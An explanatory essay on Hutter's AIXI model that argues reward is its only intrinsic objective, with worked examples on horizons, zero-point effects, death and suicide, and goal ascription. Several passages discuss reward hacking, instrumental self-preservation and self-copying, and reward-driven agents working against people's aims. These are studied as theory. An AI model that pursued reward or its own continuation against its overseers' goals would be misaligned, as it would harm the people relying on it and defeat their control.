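# Reward as AIXI's only intrinsic objective, and its gap from the goals people state

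## How AIXI works and where reward enters it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from the results of its actions, and plans with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and developed it at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a textbook that teaches the prerequisites more gently and covers the progress made in the two decades between the books. AIXI combines two older theories, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s and sequential decision theory, which is the mathematics of choosing actions whose consequences arrive over time.

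AIXI is also a reinforcement learner. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it acts to collect as much reward as it can. People who set up such an agent usually want something to happen in the world, such as a clean room or a won game, and they use reward to bring it about. But AIXI's formula contains a sum of rewards and no term for the clean room. How far maximizing reward can diverge from achieving the intended goal depends on the details of how AIXI works.

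### Two machines and two tapes

The agent interacts in cycles with its environment, which is everything that is not the agent. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes a reward and an observation on another for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

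AIXI receives reward the same way it receives a camera image, as symbols that the environment writes on its input tape. The agent does not compute its own reward, and it has no second channel for checking where the number came from. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) notes in its summary of the model that the environment can compute the reward from the whole history of the interaction, not only from the latest action. Whatever produces the number, whether a person with a button, a sensor, or a program that counts points, is part of the environment.

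Before reward is introduced, the setup is symmetrical, and either machine could be the agent. Hutter deliberately breaks the symmetry because humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Only the agent has to learn from the other machine, though Hutter adds that this does not stop it from becoming more intelligent than its environment. He gives the same reasoning in his original report, where he calls reward "credit".

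The tape setup is meant to let humans decide what is good, but it does not fully ensure that they do. In the model, the environment as a whole writes the reward. Humans are one part of that environment, and they decide what is good only as long as the number on the tape is the one they meant to send.

### An agent that knows its environment

The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that specifies the next action for every possible history. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect over the rest of its life if it follows that policy.

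In the simplest case, the agent knows exactly how its environment works, and nothing in it is random. Each policy then leads to one fixed history, and the agent chooses the policy whose history has the largest total reward. If actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite, there are only finitely many behaviors to compare. Hutter finds this unremarkable because assuming a completely known environment makes the problem trivial.

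Randomness makes it only a little harder. Let μ be the true probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. The best achievable value after a history *h* is then

$$V^*(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r+V^*(hae)\,\bigr]$$

Here *a* is an action, *e* is a percept that might follow it, *r* is the reward in that percept, and *hae* is the history after both are added. For each action, the agent adds the reward in each possible percept to the best value still available afterwards, and averages these sums over the percepts. It then takes the action with the highest average. The value after the last cycle is zero, so the calculation can start at that cycle and work backwards. Because the equation adds up all the reward still to come, the agent will go without reward now if doing so leads to a larger total.

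AIXI treats its entire history as its state, so no state ever occurs twice. It therefore doesn't need the assumption, usually made in textbook reinforcement learning, that the present state of the world contains everything relevant to what happens next.

### From one known environment to all computable ones

AIXI does not know the true environment μ, so it considers every program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs percepts, including rewards. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. AIXI gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor. AIXI also keeps every hypothesis that still fits the facts, a principle Hutter traces to Epicurus.

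The weighted combination of all these programs is the universal mixture, which Hutter writes as ξ. The probability that it gives to a series of percepts is the summed weight of all the programs that would output those percepts in response to the agent's actions. Put ξ where μ stood, and the result is AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole definition on one line:

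$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *q* stands for a program and ℓ(*q*) for its length. *U* is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and *U*(*q*, *a*₁..*a*ₘ) is the series of percepts that *q* outputs when given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches every percept so far and the particular future being considered. This sum is the weight of that future.

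The square bracket holds the rewards in that future, from the present cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*. To the left of it, each Σ averages over the observation *o* and reward *r* that might arrive in one cycle, and each "max" represents the agent picking its best action when that cycle comes. The two alternate because a later choice can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The "arg max" returns the action that scores highest instead of the score. AIXI performs that action, receives an actual observation and reward, and repeats the calculation.

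The formula has no separate learning rule. Hutter explains that AIXI learns by elimination. A program that predicts the wrong percept fails the matching condition and drops out. Random environments need no special treatment either, because they amount to mixtures of deterministic ones.

Reward appears in two places. It is part of the percepts that programs must match, so it serves as evidence about the environment, just as observations do. It is also the only thing inside the square bracket, which gives the score of a future. Observations can change what AIXI expects, and therefore what it does, but they add nothing to that score. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward sum with general utility functions, which makes the agent a generalization of AIXI rather than the original.

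### A small case by hand

In a simple example, an agent has two levers, left and right, and lives for two cycles. It observes only its reward, which is 0 or 1. There are only three environment hypotheses, while the real mixture has infinitely many, most of them far longer.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Rewards it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 4/16 | Left pays 1, right pays 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 2/16 | Right pays 1, left pays 0 |
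| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | Left pays 0 in the first cycle and 1 in the second; right pays 0 |

The weights add up to 7/16. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. This doesn't change any decision, because it multiplies both levers' scores by the same factor.

The expected first reward is 4/7 for left and 2/7 for right. But AIXI counts the rewards from both cycles, so it also has to compute what it would do next in each case.

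Suppose AIXI pulls left first. If A is true, it gets 1, pulls left again and ends with 2. If B or C is true, it gets nothing from the first pull. B is then twice as probable as C, so it pulls right, which gives 1 under B and 0 under C. The expected total is 4/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 1 + 1/7 × 0 = 10/7, or about 1.43.

Suppose it pulls right instead. If B is true, it collects 1, pulls right again and ends with 2. If A or C is true, it collects nothing, then switches to left, which yields 1 in the second cycle under either. The expected total is 4/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 2 + 1/7 × 1 = 9/7, or about 1.29.

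AIXI pulls left, but the margin is half what it would be on the first reward alone, because pulling right is more informative. Whatever the result of pulling right, the agent then knows which lever will give reward in the second cycle. AIXI's formula has no bonus for curiosity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that the agent explores only where it expects the information to be useful for reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

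The percept then arrives with a reward of 0. Hypothesis A predicted 1, so A is ruled out. B and C keep their weights of 2/16 and 1/16, which normalize to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The expected reward is now 2/3 for right and 1/3 for left, so AIXI switches to right.

AIXI pulls the levers in the same order whether they open a door or water a plant, as long as the hypotheses attach the same rewards to them, because the calculation does not depend on what else the levers do.

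### How far ahead AIXI looks

The formula requires a choice of the last cycle *m*, which sets the horizon, the number of future cycles whose rewards count. Hutter calls this choice the only significant arbitrariness in the model. If the agent's lifetime is known, it can serve as the horizon. Usually it is not known, and the common alternative is discounting, which allows an infinite lifetime but gives later rewards less weight.

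Under geometric discounting, a reward *k* cycles ahead is multiplied by γ to the power of *k*, where γ is slightly below 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an effective horizon for this case as the number of cycles after which all remaining rewards can add no more than some small amount to the discounted total. With γ at 0.99, all rewards from 459 cycles ahead onwards can make up at most 1 percent of the largest possible total, so an agent with a formally infinite lifetime in practice plans a few hundred cycles ahead.

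Letting the horizon grow without limit can make an agent put off reward forever. In Hutter's example, an agent may take *l* days of holiday after √*l* consecutive days of work, and only holidays bring reward. If it lives for 10,100 days, it does best to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. With no last day, working longer first always allows a longer holiday, so the agent never stops working and its total reward is zero. The problem is in the objective, since an agent that knew the environment perfectly would do the same.

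Genewein and colleagues agree that no discounting method is uniquely right for tasks without an end. A designer therefore has to choose both what earns reward and how heavily the agent weights later reward.

### An agent that nobody can run

No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. The formula includes all programs, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever output its next percept or run forever without producing one.

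AIXI is further from being computable than Hutter first thought. He had described its actions as limit-computable, which means that a program could output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody could tell when it had settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this fails for AIXI with an infinite discounted horizon, as Hutter's 2005 book defined it. No limiting procedure can reliably detect an exact tie between two actions, and the book's definition of value counted only futures in which the percepts never stop. Actions are limit-computable again if one accepts an action whose value is within a small margin of the best and defines value by a recursion like the one above. Leike and Hutter thought limit-computability mattered because a model that no ordinary computer could even approach in the limit would be useless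 as a guide to practical research.

Approximating AIXI by brute force is still hopeless. Hutter constructed a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, which does at least as well as any agent limited to programs of length *l* and computing time *t* per cycle. It needs time of the order of *t* × 2ˡ, and for programs of 300 bits the second factor is above 10⁹⁰. Rougher approximations do run. Hutter recounts that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

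People study AIXI anyway because its definition lets them work out exactly what a perfect reward maximizer would do, without guessing at the quirks of a particular program. Hutter describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Genewein and colleagues use it as an upper limit on machine intelligence. They compare the gap between AIXI and working AI to the gap between thermodynamics and a recipe for building a combustion engine, and they grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

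AIXI is an "upper limit" only in the sense that it earns at least as much expected reward as any other agent on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. It does not do best in every environment. Hutter gives a pair of environments in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none ever again. The right action in one is the wrong action in the other, so no agent can be safe in both. The average also depends on the universal machine that fixes the program lengths, and a bad choice of machine can ruin the agent's performance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI is convinced that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever, so it has little reason to test that belief.

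The two-machine setup is a further idealization. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as an object in the world whose parts other objects can affect.

None of these difficulties affects the square bracket. Kim and Lee's agent uses no environment hypotheses and predicts its future discounted reward directly from its history and the action it is considering. It then picks the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random exploration. It maximizes the same quantity as AIXI by a different method.

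## What it means that reward is AIXI's only intrinsic objective

An agent's intrinsic objective is what it pursues as an end in itself. Anything it pursues as a means to that objective is instrumental. Someone saving up for a house wants the savings instrumentally, and would have no reason to keep saving if a relative gave them a house. AIXI's only intrinsic objective is the sum of its future rewards, because its formula ranks actions by nothing else.

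Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, similarly distinguishes the instrumental expected value of an action from the intrinsic reward of an outcome in human decisions. Aronowitz argues that these two don't capture everything that humans and other animals value, because the way they divide up the possibilities can also carry reward. This can't happen for AIXI, because its possibilities are all the percepts that might arrive, and it can't choose how to divide them.

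### What people confuse with an intrinsic objective

AIXI can put great effort into things other than reward. Hutter imagines it as the brain of a humanoid robot and expects that it would improve itself, and probably copy itself, if this increased its reward. It would also have to keep its battery charged. Hutter suggests making the battery level part of the reward, so that charging is rewarded directly. Even then, AIXI would charge the battery only to get reward. If an engineer reversed the sign of the battery term, so that a lower level gave more reward, AIXI would let the battery run down as far as it could without losing later reward.

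Machine-learning researchers use "intrinsic reward" to mean a bonus that the designer computes from the agent's own experience to encourage exploration. For example, the agent might get a bonus for an observation that it has rarely seen or failed to predict. AIXI's reward is extrinsic in this sense, because the environment sends it. It is still AIXI's intrinsic objective in the sense that AIXI pursues it for its own sake.

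The two kinds of agent also behave differently. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between "inspection" and "play". Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play keeps the display running, and it responds to button presses with random digits and colors according to a rule the agent already knows. The paper proves that an agent whose reward is the surprise of each observation will always choose play, under any geometric discount, because the display keeps producing outcomes the agent cannot predict, even though the agent learns nothing from them. It also identifies some other bonuses that always favor the more informative policy when the number of possible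 worlds is finite.

Suppose instead that the environment gives a reward of 1 for correctly guessing, right after startup, whether the alarm will ever ring, and no other reward. A reward maximizer that knows these rules will inspect. If no reward depends on the alarm or the display, the agent has no preference between the two modes. Hutter lists as an open question whether AIXI would need an extra reward for curiosity. Such a reward would be more than a technique for learning faster, because it would change what AIXI maximizes.

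Value is AIXI's forecast of reward, and the forecast can be wrong. AIXI always picks the action with the highest value, but it does not pursue high value for its own sake either. In the two-lever example, the first pull gives less reward than AIXI expected, but the formula counts only the missing reward as a loss, not the wrong forecast. An agent that pursued high forecasts for their own sake would have reason to avoid evidence that might lower them, whereas AIXI seeks out such evidence whenever the result should help it get more reward.

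The last confusion is between reward and pleasure. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares reinforcement learners with hedonistic act utilitarians, who judge each act by the total pleasure it produces. It argues that many classic problems of utilitarianism reappear in AI safety research, especially in reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing the task. AIXI and the utilitarian both add up a quantity and choose the act with the largest total, but the utilitarian adds up everyone's pleasure, while AIXI adds up numbers on its own input tape. Nothing in AIXI's definition implies that receiving those numbers feels like anything. Whether AIXI is conscious does not affect what it maximizes, and Hutter leaves that question to philosophers because he considers it unclear whether anyone can say anything rigorous about it.

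### Two futures with the same rewards

The argument that AIXI cares about reward alone has three premises:

1. AIXI ranks actions only by the total reward it expects to follow from them.
2. Reward reaches AIXI as a bare number that does not indicate what it is for.
3. Observations affect the ranking only as evidence about later reward.

Therefore AIXI is indifferent between any two futures with the same sequence of rewards, however different the worlds behind them.

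Strictly, the conclusion follows from the first premise alone. The other premises rule out ways a designer's purpose might still enter AIXI's objective.

The reward does not include the designer's reason for giving it. Hutter gives the example of a chess program that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The +1 that follows checkmate is the same symbol as a +1 that follows a well-made cup of tea. A designer could attach the message "this is for winning", but AIXI would receive this as an observation, and so only as evidence. If such messages have been reliable, AIXI will follow them closely because doing so increases its expected reward. A message with no bearing on later reward has no effect on what AIXI does.

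Suppose AIXI controls the gates of a reservoir for 100 days. Each day it receives a reward of 1 if the water is above a mark, and 0 otherwise. In one future it releases the surplus into irrigation canals, and the valley downstream has a good harvest. In another it releases the surplus into the sea, and the crops die. The water stays above the mark every day in both futures, so AIXI receives a total reward of 100 in each.

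AIXI would remain indifferent to the crops even if it had a camera trained on them and had predicted their death weeks ahead. If the two policies tie exactly in expected reward, the choice between them has to be arbitrary. Hutter suggests taking the one that comes first in alphabetical order, in which case the harvest would depend on how somebody had labeled the gates.

Exact ties between actions should be rare. AIXI's mixture includes hypotheses in which dead crops lead to lower reward, perhaps because angry farmers drain the reservoir, and others in which dead crops lead to higher reward. Unless these cancel out, AIXI will prefer one of the gates, possibly strongly. It might protect the valley for years as a result. But the preference comes entirely from the reward it expects later, and would disappear if AIXI became certain that the farmers could do nothing to affect its reward.

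AIXI is also indifferent between some reward sequences that differ. Without discounting, it values a reward of 1 today and 0 tomorrow the same as 0 today and 1 tomorrow. It also values a certain reward of 1 the same as a fair coin toss between 0 and 2. A designer who wants steady performance, or wants to avoid rare disasters, has to build that preference into the rewards, because AIXI has no intrinsic preference for steadiness or safety.

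### Learning what pays

AIXI's goal from the start is to maximize reward, but a common way of describing reinforcement learning seems to conflict with this. Genewein and colleagues write that the reward signal "gives partial information about the task", and that AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function. Hutter introduces AIXI as an answer to the problem that people rarely know in advance which utility function an agent should maximize. These descriptions could suggest that AIXI begins with no goal and learns one from its surroundings, so that it would acquire the goal of winning at chess if placed in front of a chessboard.

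Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, rejects this picture, arguing that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. AIXI has that goal from its first cycle, before it has learned anything. At the chessboard it learns that reward follows wins, which makes winning a means to reward. The uncertainty that Genewein and colleagues describe is real, but it is about how to get reward, not whether to pursue it.

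Suppose that after a thousand games of chess, AIXI starts to receive a reward of −1 for a win and +1 for a loss. It will probably go on winning for a few games, because its best hypotheses still predict the old rewards. Once the evidence has shifted its beliefs, it will start losing on purpose, and everything it learned about chess will still be useful for that. An agent that had acquired the goal of winning would keep trying to win and accept the lower reward.

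Dewey argues that because maximizing reward does not match human goals, advanced reward-maximizing agents will often work at cross-purposes to people. Dewey's alternative is an agent that treats its experience as evidence about which utility function to maximize. The claim about cross-purposes needs more support than the claim that AIXI's only goal is reward. An agent indifferent to the crops has no reason to kill them, and as long as its reward depends on a healthy valley, it has good reason to keep them alive. Its indifference leads to conflict only when it can get more reward by acting against what people want. How often that happens depends on the environment and the reward rule, neither of which is specified in AIXI's definition.

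### Where zero lies

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change which action is best for AIXI, as long as its beliefs about the environment stay the same. If the constant is 10, for example, every expected total reward becomes ten times as large, so the action with the highest total still has the highest total.

Adding a constant to every reward can change AIXI's preferences. Adding 1 raises every total by the same amount if all futures contain the same number of percepts, but if some futures are shorter, their totals rise by less. The designer's choice of zero point can therefore determine whether AIXI prefers a long future or a short one.

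AIXI's hypotheses include futures that break off, because no general method can filter out all the programs that stop producing percepts. The probabilities that the universal mixture assigns to the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. A distribution with this shortfall is called a semimeasure. In the recursive equation for value, the missing probability is not attached to any reward or later value, so it contributes zero.

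A small example shows the effect. An agent that knows its environment has a safe action and a lethal one. Both pay *c* at each step, and a reward at step *t* has weight 2^−*t*. Each time the agent takes the lethal action, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends at once, before the percept arrives. If the agent always takes the same action, the values are

$$V_{\text{safe}}=\sum_{t\ge 1}2^{-t}c=c,\qquad V_{\text{lethal}}=\sum_{t\ge 1}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}c=\frac{c}{3}$$

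The second factor of 2^−*t* is the chance that the agent is still receiving percepts at step *t*. The agent avoids the lethal action if *c* is positive, because *c* is then greater than *c*/3, and seeks it if *c* is negative, because *c*/3 is then greater.

| Reward per step (safe, lethal) | Value of safe | Value of lethal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/3 | Safe |
| 10, 10 | 10 | 10/3 | Safe |
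| −1, −1 | −1 | −1/3 | Lethal |
| 1, 4 | 1 | 4/3 | Lethal |
| 2, 5 | 2 | 5/3 | Safe |

The last two rows differ only in that the designer has added 1 to both rewards. This changes the choice even though all the rewards in those rows are positive, so negative rewards are only the most dramatic case of this effect.

Reward conventions that look interchangeable can lead AIXI to behave differently. Hutter suggests 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad" when there are only two rewards. A designer could instead use 0 for good and −1 for bad, and AIXI would behave identically in a task of fixed length. But if the agent can end the task, the second convention makes ending it at least as good as any other outcome.

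### Death and suicide

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy needs a new percept before it can produce another action, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again. They prove that a value-maximizing agent treats this exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to program the zero, or any concept of death, into the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the same interpretation to the agent's actions. If a policy's action probabilities sum to less than one, it describes an agent that at some point fails to act and ceases to exist.

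Martin and colleagues prove that the pattern in the example holds for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Self-preservation is thus instrumental for AIXI, and whether it avoids or seeks death depends on the reward range, which a designer might choose without much thought.

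A designer can remove this dependence by adding an explicit death state to the environment model and giving it a reward, which then shifts along with all the others. Hutter's remarks on suicide similarly assume that percepts continue after death, so AIXI's choice depends on its beliefs about them. He thinks AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever after death, and probably would not if it expected minimal reward.

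The results change when the agent has to learn about its environment. An agent never observes its own death, so all its evidence comes from times it survived. In the example with a one-half risk, each survival doubles the odds of a hypothesis that predicts the same percepts but no risk, relative to the true hypothesis. After ten survivals the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,024, while the true risk is still one half. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero whatever the true risk is. AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it, because if it never jumps off a cliff, its survival is no evidence that jumping is safe.

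Martin and colleagues tentatively propose negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent is also a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself would be a serious design problem. Their own result about learning raises another difficulty, because each attempt the agent survives makes it less confident that the method works. If the method sometimes fails, the agent may learn to stop using it.

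All of this depends on reading missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death. A program that stops producing output may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. On this reading, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the agent should consider every way of spreading it over possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that assumes the worst case. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst case is zero reward forever, and the agent evaluates policies just as it would if missing probability meant death.

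If zero is not a possible reward, the two readings can favor different actions. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the lethal action gives 2, with the same discount and one-half risk as above. The safe policy is worth 1. On the death reading, the lethal policy is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. On the worst-case reading, the agent assumes it will get the minimum reward of 1 per step after the predictions stop, so the lethal policy is worth 4/3 and the agent chooses it. A third approach, which goes back to Solomonoff, ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. The lethal policy is then worth 2.

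Under the worst-case reading, the zero point also has no effect. Every continuation is endless, so adding a constant to each reward shifts every policy's worst case by the same amount. If all rewards are negative, the agent cannot escape them by steering toward missing probability, because it expects the lowest possible reward there. The suicidal agent therefore arises only under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

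## Goals as descriptions an observer gives of reward patterns

After enough practice, AIXI would play chess so well that anyone watching would say it wants to win. This is a goal ascription, an observer's description of an agent as pursuing some outcome. The observer could use it to predict AIXI's moves well, although AIXI's formula has no term for winning.

### Learning chess from the result alone

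Hutter imagines AIXI playing a long series of games against a strong opponent. A teacher sends +1 after a win, −1 after a loss and 0 at all other times. Nobody tells AIXI the rules. AIXI needs a series because a single game gives only one informative reward, which arrives when there are no moves left to improve.

At first AIXI loses every game. It tries to put off each loss for as long as possible, though it has never won and doesn't know what winning is. If every game ends in a reward of −1, longer games mean fewer losses before AIXI's last cycle, which gives it a reason to hold out. It would not have this reason if a loss gave 0 and a win gave 1.

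AIXI also makes many illegal moves. If each one immediately loses the game, AIXI quickly learns which moves are legal, which covers most of the rules of chess. It then learns which positions are lost, which positions lead to those, and so on backwards. At this stage it might survive for 20 to 40 moves against a master.

AIXI learns what counts as winning last. It may find out by winning a few games by luck, or guess from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent brings a positive reward. It can then work out that the best strategy is minimax, which means choosing the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest replies. Hutter expects AIXI to beat every grandmaster from then on, and to exploit the weaknesses of imperfect opponents.

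This argument is informal. Hutter's proof covers only an agent that already knows its environment, including the opponent's strategy, and shows that this agent plays minimax. An observer who watched AIXI halfway through its training would say that it wants to avoid checkmate, and a later observer would say that it wants to win. AIXI's objective is the same at both times, and only its knowledge of where reward comes from has changed.

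*Universal Intelligence* (2007) explains why a designer might choose this arrangement. Building a goal into an agent would limit it to that goal. Explaining the goal in words requires an agent with a good command of language, and doesn't work well even on a dog or a cat. A reward signal avoids both problems. The agent's goal is then fixed in a narrow sense, as an animal's goal might be to get treats, but flexible in a broad sense, because getting treats may require doing a trick or solving a puzzle. The paper places the broad goal outside the agent, as "implicitly defined by the environment". In Hutter's example, it lies in the teacher's rule for sending rewards.

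### A weak claim and a strong claim

Someone who denies that AIXI has the goal of winning at chess could be making a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim is that AIXI doesn't store this goal anywhere, because chess appears only in its hypotheses about what brings reward. The strong claim is that there is no fact about AIXI's goals beyond what an observer finds useful to say. If the strong claim is right, "AIXI wants reward" is also just a convenient description.

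The reversal from the previous section, in which losses start to bring reward after a thousand games, provides a test. AIXI learns to lose on purpose, and an agent that valued checkmate itself would not. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define both kinds of agent for the case of a single action:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r,\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

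*B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to reaching state *s*, such as a position on the board, if it takes action *a*. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability it assigns to receiving reward *r* in that state. The designers set the utility function *u* to 1 for winning positions and −1 for losing ones.

Suppose the agent chooses a strategy for a whole game. Playing to win succeeds 95 percent of the time, playing to lose also succeeds 95 percent of the time, and there are no draws. Once the agent has learned which results bring reward, it assigns these values:

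| Agent | Result that brings +1 | Value of playing to win | Value of playing to lose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | Win | 0.9 | −0.9 | Win |
| Reward agent | Loss | −0.9 | 0.9 | Lose |
| Utility agent | Win | 0.9 | −0.9 | Win |
| Utility agent | Loss | 0.9 | −0.9 | Win |

As long as wins bring reward, the two agents' choices are indistinguishable. The reversal changes *B*(*r* | *s*), a belief that evidence can overturn, but not *u*, where the utility agent stores the goal of winning. AIXI has nothing that corresponds to *u*, so the weak claim is correct. Making AIXI value checkmate for its own sake would require replacing the reward sum with a utility function, as Wyeth and Hutter do in their generalization.

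The reversal also challenges the strong claim. People who say that AIXI wants to win should expect it to keep trying to win, while people who say that it wants reward should expect it to start losing. The second prediction is correct. A defender of the strong claim can reply that "AIXI wants reward" is just useful in more situations than "AIXI wants to win". Whether it is more than useful depends on how observers decide which goal to attribute to AIXI.

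### The model of checkmate inside AIXI

One objection to the weak claim is that AIXI's beliefs contain a detailed model of checkmate. AIXI looks for moves that lead to checkmate and plays them for that reason. If a person did this, most people would say the person's goal was checkmate.

However, the model is part of a belief about what brings reward. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable reward function as well as to every computable environment. Its hypotheses include "wins bring reward", "losses bring reward", and "the teacher's signal brings reward, whatever happens on the board". AIXI's percepts determine how much weight each hypothesis keeps. Percepts can't count against a utility function, because a utility function makes no predictions.

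AIXI can use the same model equally well to lose on purpose after the reversal, so the model alone does not make it try to win.

The objection is correct that winning is an instrumental goal for AIXI as long as wins bring reward. "AIXI wants to win" is false only if it means that AIXI would want to win even if winning brought no reward.

### Agents and devices

The strong claim draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for explaining what a thing does. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a thing's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, while someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents, since when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying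 to do. The paper adds that a mathematical treatment would need to define goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal, assuming that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the goal of reaching the ground, which would not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is much simpler to describe as an agent. Although it reacts to each position without looking ahead, a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it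 wants to win at the game of go" is short.

An observer begins by giving each kind of description a probability of one half, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid y)=\frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y)+M_d(y)},\qquad M_g(y)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y)$$

Here *y* is the series of actions the observer has seen, given the system's inputs. The term π*ᵤ*(*y*) is the probability that an agent with goal *u*, making occasional random errors, would act that way, and *wᵤ* is the weight of that goal. *M_d* is a similar average over devices.

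Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent descriptions allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was in front of them, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so lower is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

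| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing balloons partway, if goals can change | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if goals cannot change | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
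| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". The path with a change of balloon looks like that of an agent or a device depending on whether the observer allows goals to change.

In the chess reversal, suppose an observer sees only the board and considers three goals for AIXI: winning, losing and drawing. For a thousand games, the observer infers that the goal is winning. Then AIXI starts to lose on purpose, and the observer has to conclude that its goal has changed. The method of Orseau and colleagues assigns a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) to a change of goal at step *t*. If each game counts as one step, the change has a prior probability of about one in a thousand, which a run of deliberate losses would soon outweigh.

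Now suppose another observer also sees the rewards and counts "reward" among AIXI's possible goals. This observer can explain AIXI's play without assuming that its goal ever changed. If the teacher reverses the rule ten times, the observer who sees only the board must accept ten unexplained changes of goal. The observer who sees the rewards can predict each change in AIXI's play, so every reversal adds to the evidence that its goal is reward.

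An observer who leaves reward out of consideration can never identify it as the system's goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that any measurement of whether, or how far, a system is an agent must be relative to a reference frame. The chess case suggests that the same holds for identifying the system's goal, because the answer depends on whether the observer counts reward among the visible inputs.

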